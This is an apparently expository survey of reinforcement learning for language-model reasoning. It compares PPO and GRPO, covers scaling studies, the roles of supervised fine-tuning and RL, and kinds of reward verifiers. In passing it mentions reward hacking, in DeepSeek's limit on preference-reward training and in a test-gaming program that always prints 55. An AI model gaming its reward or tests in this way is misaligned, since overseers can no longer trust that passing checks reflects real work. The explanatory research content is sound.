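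The value model also needs its own preparation and settings. Shen and colleagues gave theirs a higher learning rate than the reasoner's, two passes over each batch instead of one, and a looser limit on the size of its gradients. They pretrained the value model on solutions from models of different strengths, because the starting model rarely got long solutions right. Only 5.0% of its solutions longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 updates. Pretraining on this mixture led to faster learning and a higher final score than using the starting model's solutions alone, though the two datasets also differed in size. To use this method, a team must already have stronger models to sample from.

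GRPO also has settings to tune. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, the best KL coefficients were 0.0075 and 0.01, and accuracy was much lower at 0.04, the value from the original GRPO experiment. A group of four solutions did better than a group of two, but increasing the group to eight added little.

Sampling several solutions to each problem doesn't require more solutions in total, because a batch can contain fewer problems. A batch of 512 problems with eight solutions each contains as many solutions as a batch of 4,096 problems with one each. The smaller set of problems may matter little, since Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found almost no difference between 8, 16, 24 and 32 solutions per problem when the total stayed fixed. The most successful PPO recipes, VAPO and the recipe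 from Hu and colleagues, also sample several solutions to each problem.

Larger groups give GRPO a more accurate baseline, but with diminishing returns. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that, for a problem the reasoner solves half the time, increasing the group from 8 solutions to 16 reduces the standard error of the baseline from 0.19 to 0.13.

The more serious drawback of groups is that GRPO can't compute any advantage in a group until its slowest solution is finished. If 5% of solutions run very long, a group of eight contains at least one of them 34% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 56% of the time. Many training systems keep updating the reasoner while the remaining solutions run, so by the time a group is complete, its text comes from an older version of the reasoner.

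### Tasks with many turns

Waiting matters most for agents, which alternate between writing text and receiving results from a tool or another environment. A single attempt may take many turns, and one early mistake can ruin it. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon and the University of Texas at Austin, tested models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on two such tasks. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop, picks a product and its options, and buys it. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes to target squares, and some moves can't be undone.

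GRPO training often collapsed abruptly on both tasks, especially with the model that wrote the longest chains of thought, while PPO was more stable. Li and colleagues give two reasons. The environment adds its own randomness, which makes a group's average less reliable, and GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage even though some turns matter much more than others.

They also argue that predicting a value at every token suits these tasks badly. Within a turn the text grows by one token at a time, but between turns a whole web page may arrive at once. Their variant of PPO treats each turn as one action. The value model makes one prediction, $V_n$, just before the model's $n$-th response. In the simplest case, with no discount and $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of the whole response is

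$$
\hat{A}_n = V_{n+1} - V_n, \qquad \hat{A}_N = R - V_N \text{ for the last turn}
$$

If the predicted chance of buying the right product is 0.4 before a search, 0.7 after it, and 0.2 after the model selects the wrong colour, the search gets an advantage of +0.3 and the selection gets −0.5. The method uses the same amount of compute as ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues report better results than with token-level PPO on both tasks.

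But a value model is not always better on such tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with either a group average or a value model. They kept the other settings the same and repeated each run with two or three random seeds. The models trained with a value model earned more reward on single-turn reasoning puzzles and slightly less when predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. They did clearly worse on a multi-turn Sudoku task, where they filled one cell per turn and an attempt could reach 32,768 tokens.

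A plausible explanation for the Sudoku result is that, to predict whether a half-filled grid will lead to success, the value model has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle. When the researchers showed the solved grid to the value model but not to the reasoner, the value model beat the group average. At $\lambda = 1$, this extra information does not bias the reasoner's updates, because the solved grid doesn't depend on what the reasoner writes.

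Early errors may also have done lasting damage, since this value model had only 20 steps of pretraining. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore tried a mixture of the two baselines,

$$
b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V_\phi(s_{i,t})
$$

where $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is the average reward of the other solutions in the group. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, and after each batch the program moves it towards the value that would have predicted the rewards best. The mixture beat the plain value model on all four tasks in this test. Compared with the group average, it was better on the reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, level on program prediction, and still behind on Sudoku. These are rewards during training, not scores on new problems, and the runs with a value model used more compute.

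GRPO is therefore the safer choice when solutions are short or take little compute to sample, and when a team lacks the memory for a value model or the time to prepare one. PPO makes the most sense when each attempt is long and takes a lot of compute and the outcome is predictable partway through, or when the value model can see a reference solution. Shen and colleagues cite two other 2026 projects, SAO and CompactionRL, that used PPO with single solutions to train large mixture-of-experts models as agents.

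### Would the ranking hold with more compute?

An algorithm that leads after a short run may not lead after a long one. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out mathematics problems to a curve in the compute used, $C$:

$$
R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}
$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods both start at 0.2 and have $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,000 GPU-hours. The first has $A = 0.60$ and $B = 2$, and the second has $A = 0.65$ and $B = 1$. After 4,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 0.52 to 0.50, but after 32,000 GPU-hours the second leads by 0.62 to 0.60.

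Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, and the CISPO and GSPO losses had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO's. Dividing advantages by a standard deviation made little difference. The researchers combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted its curve on the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and correctly predicted its performance up to 100,000. When they reversed one choice at a time in shorter runs, the ceiling hardly moved, which suggests that an improvement measured against a weak recipe can largely disappear in a strong one. Going back to DAPO's loss, for example, mainly lowered efficiency, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77.

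Three repeats of ScaleRL gave an error margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling, which is close to the 2.2-point advantage that Shen and colleagues found for a value model at 397 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues did not systematically test how much their results vary between runs. The ScaleRL margin is only a rough guide to that variation, because the two figures measure different things.

Khatri and colleagues compared only recipes with group baselines. Their label "PPO-off-policy" refers to a schedule for sampling and updating, not to training with a value model. Researchers could also use their method to compare the ceilings of PPO and GRPO, but in August 2026 Venkatraman and colleagues still listed a comparison of scaling trends with and without value models as future work.

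## What does reinforcement learning add to supervised fine-tuning?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it gave the base version of DeepSeek-V3 a template for writing its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. It then ran GRPO with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Over 10,400 steps, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 solutions scored 86.7%.

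The solutions grew much longer during training, and more of them checked earlier steps or tried a second approach. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so part of the final score came from the higher limit. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn long chains of thought from answer checks alone. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn to reason from scratch, because the base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six.

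### How DeepSeek-R1 brought SFT back

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Because its training covered only reasoning tasks, it was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers alternated SFT and reinforcement learning in four stages:

| Stage | Training | What it repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | Thousands of examples with a conversational chain of thought | Poor readability |
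| 2. Reinforcement learning | Answer checks, plus a reward for staying in one language | Language mixing, while raising accuracy |
| 3. SFT | Filtered solutions from the model itself, plus examples of writing and other tasks | Weakness outside reasoning |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Rules for reasoning tasks, reward models for helpfulness and safety | Remaining mismatch with users' preferences |

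The language reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, so a text with 900 English words out of 1,000 scores 0.9 when the target is English. This reward slightly lowered accuracy, but the researchers kept it for readability. In the fourth stage, they used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

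In this pipeline, SFT mostly changed how the model wrote and which subjects it could handle, while reinforcement learning raised its accuracy. But the stages also differed in data and compute, so the pipeline doesn't show what either method would have done in the other's place.

### Both methods on the same tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one version of a task and tested it on another. One task is a card game in which the model must combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. For example, the cards 1, 3, 5 and a queen can make 24 as 10 + 3 × 5 − 1 under the training rule and as 12 × (5 − 3) × 1 under the test rule. In the other task, the model navigates city streets using compass directions during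 training and "left" and "right" in the test.

The researchers started from a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that had already gone through some SFT, and continued with either more SFT or PPO. The table shows success on the changed version of each task. For navigation, success is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task with the changed rule | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
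|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall to 1.3% suggests the model had learned to write compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. The damage from SFT is much larger than the benefit from PPO, which was only three or four points in the card game. PPO also had help from the verifier, which commented on each answer so the model could revise it. Generalization improved with the number of revisions. Chu and colleagues also found that PPO needed the initial SFT, which made the model's output format stable enough to score.

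Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got a different ranking with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They drew the data for both methods from the same source. On average, SFT on 2,000 examples matched or beat reinforcement learning on 20,000. With the full datasets, the average scores on four sets of visual mathematics problems were:

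| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

GRPO outperforms SFT only on the strongest model, where its lead is 0.6 points and DAPO's is 2.4. Yu and colleagues attribute this pattern to how often a model produces correct solutions. A weak model rarely does, so reinforcement learning has few to learn from, and SFT helps by making them more common.

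Another possible explanation is that the SFT examples were correct solutions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version with 32 billion parameters. For the three weaker models, SFT was therefore distillation from stronger teachers, while the strongest model was partly imitating itself and had less to gain. The worked solutions may also partly explain why only 2,000 examples had such a large effect, since GRPO examples contained only a question and its answer.

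SFT also transferred better than GRPO to text-only problems in this study, which seems to contradict Chu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how closely the training solutions resemble what the model would write anyway. That would fit both results, because Yu and colleagues' solutions came from models in the same family, while the navigation data trained the model on a single rigid vocabulary.

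Reinforcement learning tends to outperform supervised fine-tuning when the starting models are already good at reasoning. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into everyday word problems and trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on them, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They compared each model's average scores in general reasoning, mathematics and programming. GRPO had the higher average in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.0 points.

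### Starting from wrong solutions

If SFT mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, its examples might not have to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, using the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B and the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. They changed a number or an operation in a correct solution and let the error carry through to the final answer. In other versions, they corrupted only the reasoning or only the answer. They varied the type of error, its position and the share of corrupted examples to create 361 training sets.

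After SFT, pass@2 was 43.6% when the training examples were correct and 13.8% when all of them were corrupt. After GRPO, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. Accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after GRPO, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.00. This correlation adds little to the result, because even the worst corrupted starting model ended within two points of the one trained on correct examples, which left little variation to predict.

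Another experiment used tiny training sets of three-line examples, some of them absurd, such as one stating that 655 + 115 = 26. GRPO reached 69.3% after SFT on eight wrong examples, 60.7% after SFT on the full set of correct GSM8K solutions, and 35.0% without SFT. Eight false sums can't teach arithmetic, so they must have taught the layout of an answer. Layout mattered a great deal because the grader counted an answer only if it followed a particular marker. With 32 attempts per problem, GRPO alone reached 80.1%, less than ten points behind the other starting points.

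Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%. False sums have no obvious advantage over true ones for teaching a layout, so differences of eight points may be partly chance. The general result is more believable than the exact figures, because nearly all the other small sets, with up to 256 examples, also beat the full GSM8K solutions. This result agrees with Pang and colleagues' finding about wrong rationales, though both studies used tasks with simple, repetitive solutions.

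### New ability or better odds?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. They compared the pass@k of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than the trained model at $k = 128$.

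A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 11% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Training made high success rates more common and low ones rarer, but also increased the number of problems the model never solved.

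A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning, and on the AIME five of six did, excluding one unclear case. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass every test.

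They also claim that the trained model's solutions were already available in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how well one model predicts a given text:

$$
\text{PPL}(o \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right)
$$

A perplexity of 1.25 means that the base model gave the tokens a typical probability of 0.8. The trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical solutions. This comparison used only two AIME problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%. The pass@k results are better evidence for the claim.

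The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six methods, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On problems like those in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Reinforcement learning therefore fell far short of making the model reliably solve in one attempt what the base model could solve in 256. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the base model still led at large $k$. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every $k$.

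### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. For a problem with success rate $p$, the benefit of a small increase in $p$ is

$$
\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}
$$

With $k = 256$, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate $p$, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, is about 198 at a success rate of 0.1% and practically zero at 12.5%. If one attempt in eight at a problem succeeds during training, pass@256 for that problem is probably close to 1 already. More training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so harm its results on other problems.

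In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of the loss in pass@256 and barely lowered pass@1. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem can look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next.

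Chen and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they changed the training. They trained mainly on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from these problems, so they gave each wrong solution a reward of −1, making the model less likely to produce it. On the 2025 AIME, their method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the two harder benchmarks from the first experiment, which have many more problems, their method left pass@256 within 0.2 points of the base model's. These results are good evidence that the loss in pass@256 is avoidable, but there is much less evidence that the method expands what a model can solve.

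*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will occur on problems whose correct solutions are rare. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, eight rollouts contain no success 92% of the time, and training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds a right one. But the loss doesn't always occur. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K and found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% and pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3%. They still conclude that training sharpened existing abilities, partly because simple classifiers that read the model's internal states detected planted mistakes no better late in training than early.

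### Problems just beyond reach

With ordinary models, nobody knows exactly which problems pre-training has covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by pre-training small models (100 million parameters) entirely on artificial arithmetic stories that took two to ten operations to solve. They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

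On problems with up to ten operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. The gain was as large as 42% when the difficulty of the training problems suited the model best, and it disappeared when those problems were familiar or far too hard.

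Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues tested standard mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily. ProRL, a 2025 project, found larger gains from reinforcement learning on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model did badly. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very small models and one kind of problem.

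Pre-training still limited what GRPO could achieve. GRPO could not transfer the model's skills to an unfamiliar story setting if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data. At 1%, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 operations, although the model had seen only two-operation examples in that setting before reinforcement learning. For the same compute, further next-token training on suitable problems followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

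*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model's existing skills more reliable can let it solve new problems. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. The chance of a fully correct solution is $0.7^{30}$, or about 0.002%, so even 256 attempts would almost always all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes about 21%. The base model could already do each step, but the problem becomes solvable in practice only after training, so the same change can be described as a new ability or as better odds.

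If a problem is too hard for any attempt to succeed, a few worked solutions can provide a way in. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training on five models. In each round they:

1. sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find the edge of the model's ability;
2. fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge;
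3. applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

Averaged over the models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the method adds a teacher, the result is better evidence for combining the two kinds of training than for reinforcement learning alone. *Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for small models. It uses GRPO on problems the model solves at least once. For the rest, a stronger model identifies the first mistake in a failed attempt and writes a correction, which becomes SFT data for the next round.

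There is also some evidence from a model's internals. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied whether a model follows a document in its prompt when the document contradicts what it has memorized. SFT and DPO both improved this, by about 6 and 9 points on one test. After either kind of training, the model still relied on nearly the same attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) as before. GRPO hardly changed the behaviour, although it improved the question-answering score that most versions of it rewarded. This skill is much simpler than solving mathematics problems, but the result shows that even a clear gain from SFT can come from mechanisms the model already had.

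### Rewards that contain no information

Some gains from reinforcement learning don't depend on a working verifier. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

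In principle, random rewards should teach a model nothing, because the updates cancel out on average, as they do in SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples. The original explanation is that clipping prevents the updates from cancelling out. The upper limit restricts probability increases for rare tokens but not common ones, so random rewards could reinforce whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes reasoning in code, which happens to work well on these problems.

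Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pre-training, which is known as contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also found that the official chat template, the formatting placed around a question, sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. The instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained on that format, gained very little.

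*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training data is clean, since none of the datasets appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That list is weak evidence of what the model has seen, and it doesn't settle whether the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work arguing that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning and that random rewards can help strong models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, models and clip settings, so they don't yet identify one cause.

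*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the effect of random rewards as a way to measure dormant ability. With identical rollouts and identical random rewards, a later pre-training checkpoint of OLMo-2 changed more than an earlier one. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt brings out a behaviour that the model already has, and some of the random updates make it more common, so neither result requires the reward to teach mathematics.

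This weakens some of the earlier evidence. A large gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5-Math model is poor evidence that the model learned from the verifier's feedback, unless the researchers also tried random rewards for comparison. Contamination can also distort pass@k comparisons, because a base model that has memorized an answer is likely to produce it at least once in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' artificial stories avoid this problem because the researchers controlled all of the models' training data.

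### When checking is easier than solving

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why reinforcement learning can beat direct training on the same data. They mostly consider human preference data, which consists of pairs of a better text $o^+$ and a worse one $o^-$. Reinforcement learning fits a reward model $r$ to these pairs, then trains the language model to get high rewards. The reward model can't contain more information about the preferences than the pairs do, and sampling from the language model adds none.

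They prove that, under ideal conditions, the extra stage changes nothing. The reward model learns to predict each preference with

$$
\Pr(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(r(o^+) - r(o^-)\big)
$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. If reinforcement learning maximises the reward plus the entropy of the output, its ideal result is

$$
\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{\exp r(o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp r(o')}
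$$

Direct training uses the same formula for preferences but puts $\log \pi(o \mid q)$ in place of $r(o)$. If the reward model can represent exactly the functions that the language model can represent as log-probabilities, both methods find the same best fit, $r = \log \hat{\pi}$. Putting this into the second formula gives $\pi^* = \hat{\pi}$, because the probabilities in the denominator add up to 1. Reinforcement learning therefore produces the same model as direct training.

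Swamy and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage in practice to a gap between generating and verifying. The rules for checking a completed Sudoku are short, while a method for completing one is much more complicated. A limited set of examples may be enough to learn the rules but not the method. Reinforcement learning can then search for a model that satisfies the rules, instead of considering every model that fits the examples. In experiments on summarizing text, they found evidence that several other explanations are incomplete, including better control of how far the model moves from its starting point. They describe their own explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

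Several of the assumptions change when the task is mathematics with an answer key. The verifier is not learned from the SFT examples. Using the key to mark each new solution right or wrong adds information that direct training on a fixed set of worked solutions lacks, so the puzzle about lost information largely disappears.

Swamy and colleagues also set aside the traditional argument that a learner benefits from experiencing and correcting its own mistakes, because a language model can't take back a token. But a reasoning model can write that an earlier line was wrong and continue from a corrected version, as R1-Zero often did. Training on its own text gives it practice at making these corrections. For long chains of thought, this benefit may matter as much as the gap between generating and verifying.

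In practice, reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples, so the least realistic assumption is that it finds the best possible model for a given verifier. Clay and colleagues' smaller model never learned its film quotation, although a quotation is trivial to check, and Zhang and colleagues' models gained nothing from problems that were far too hard. An easy check is useful only if some attempts pass it, and SFT is one way to produce such attempts. When there is no answer key, as with many proofs, checking may also be difficult, and the advantage then depends on how good a verifier the developers can build.

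## What kinds of verifier supply the reward, and how are they trained?

Some verifiers are programs that apply fixed rules, and others are models trained to judge solutions. The trained models work on more tasks but are less reliable. The table lists the main kinds, from fixed rules to learned models.

| Verifier | What it reads | What it returns | What it learns from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
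| Answer matching | A final answer and a reference answer | 1 or 0 | Nothing | Bad reasoning, and right answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | A program | 1 or 0, or the share of tests passed | Nothing | Errors on untested inputs |
| Formal proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Accept or reject | Nothing | A statement that differs from the original problem |
| Outcome reward model | A question and a solution | The probability that the answer is right | Solutions labelled by their final answers | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
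| Process reward model | A question and a solution split into steps | A probability for each step | Labels for individual steps | Errors that the labels also miss |
| Generative verifier | A question, a solution and sometimes a reference answer | A written critique and a verdict | Example critiques, or solutions labelled right or wrong | Errors it can't find by reasoning |
| Rubric judge | A question, a response and written criteria | A weighted score | Often only its general training | Qualities that the criteria leave out |

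### Checks by a program

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern systems often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification, which lets them accept 2/4 when the reference is 1/2. Rules still miss some equivalent answers, such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes" (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*).

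Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. If the only test is that the tenth Fibonacci number is 55, a program that always prints 55 passes. More tests make it harder for an incorrect program to pass, but they can rarely cover every possible input.

Lean is a programming language in which theorems and their proofs are both code. For example, the statement A → (B → A) means that if A is true, then B implies A. One proof in Lean is `fun a _ => a`, a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the proof of A. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. It doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so a correct proof of a mistranslated statement also passes.

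Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, used Lean to reward separate parts of a response. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes an argument and a Lean proof for the statement, does the same for its negation, and explains why neither might follow. Training uses GRPO with the advantage

$$
A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{global}} + \lambda \sum_r M_{i,t,r}\, A_{i,r}^{\text{local}}
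$$

The global advantage compares whole responses by their final answer and format. The local advantage, weighted by $\lambda$, compares part $r$ with the same part of the other responses. $M_{i,t,r}$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to part $r$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a response has a valid proof but the wrong final answer. If its global advantage is −0.6, the local advantage for the part with the proof is +1.0, and $\lambda = 0.5$, then the tokens in that part get an advantage of −0.1 instead of −0.6.

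On six logic benchmarks, the method improved average results by 1.8% to 6.4% over the strongest baseline, depending on the model. The model could also repair rejected proofs at test time, so the training reward explains only part of the gain. Lean cannot confirm the answer "unknown", because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

### Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model is trained on solutions whose answers have been checked, and can then score a solution without a reference answer. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoner on about 7,500 school arithmetic problems, stopping after two passes because its solutions became less varied after that. They then generated 100 solutions per problem, which gave about 750,000 labelled examples for training the verifier. The verifier predicted after every token whether the solution would be correct, and was trained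 with the same squared-error loss as PPO's value model. Adding the ordinary next-token loss improved it further.

A verifier that predicts after every token worked better than one that predicts only at the end, which soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions help the verifier learn to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers. They also found that a large reasoner with a small verifier did much better than a small reasoner with a large verifier, which they take as a sign that the verifier may rely more on rough cues than on thorough checking.

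Outcome reward models can also use the cross-entropy loss,

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\big]
$$

where $y$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the predicted probability that the solution is correct. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.3 if it is wrong.

The labels are a weakness because a solution with wrong steps still gets a label of 1 if its final answer is correct. In the sum of primes, a reasoner might write 17 + 11 = 27 and then 27 + 13 = 41. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer is still 77, which is correct.

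### Are step labels worth the cost?

A process reward model learns from a label $y_i$ for each of the $K$ steps in a solution:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]
$$

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward model, using a language model with 70 billion parameters and the GSM8K problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels.

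The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. All the results below involve choosing among 96 solutions:

| Training of the reasoner | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Wrong steps despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
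| SFT on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, without SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | The same outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | The same process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

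The two reward models did about equally well. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% means little, because disagreement between annotators alone could put either figure anywhere from under 1% to over 6%. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on, probably because it isn't given the reference answer, so correct steps are its best evidence for a correct answer. The process reward model started from the outcome reward model's parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of step labels.

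Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear advantage for step labels on the harder problems of MATH. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned their reward models from the base version of GPT-4. Annotators labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. On 500 test problems with 1,860 candidate solutions each, the process reward model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

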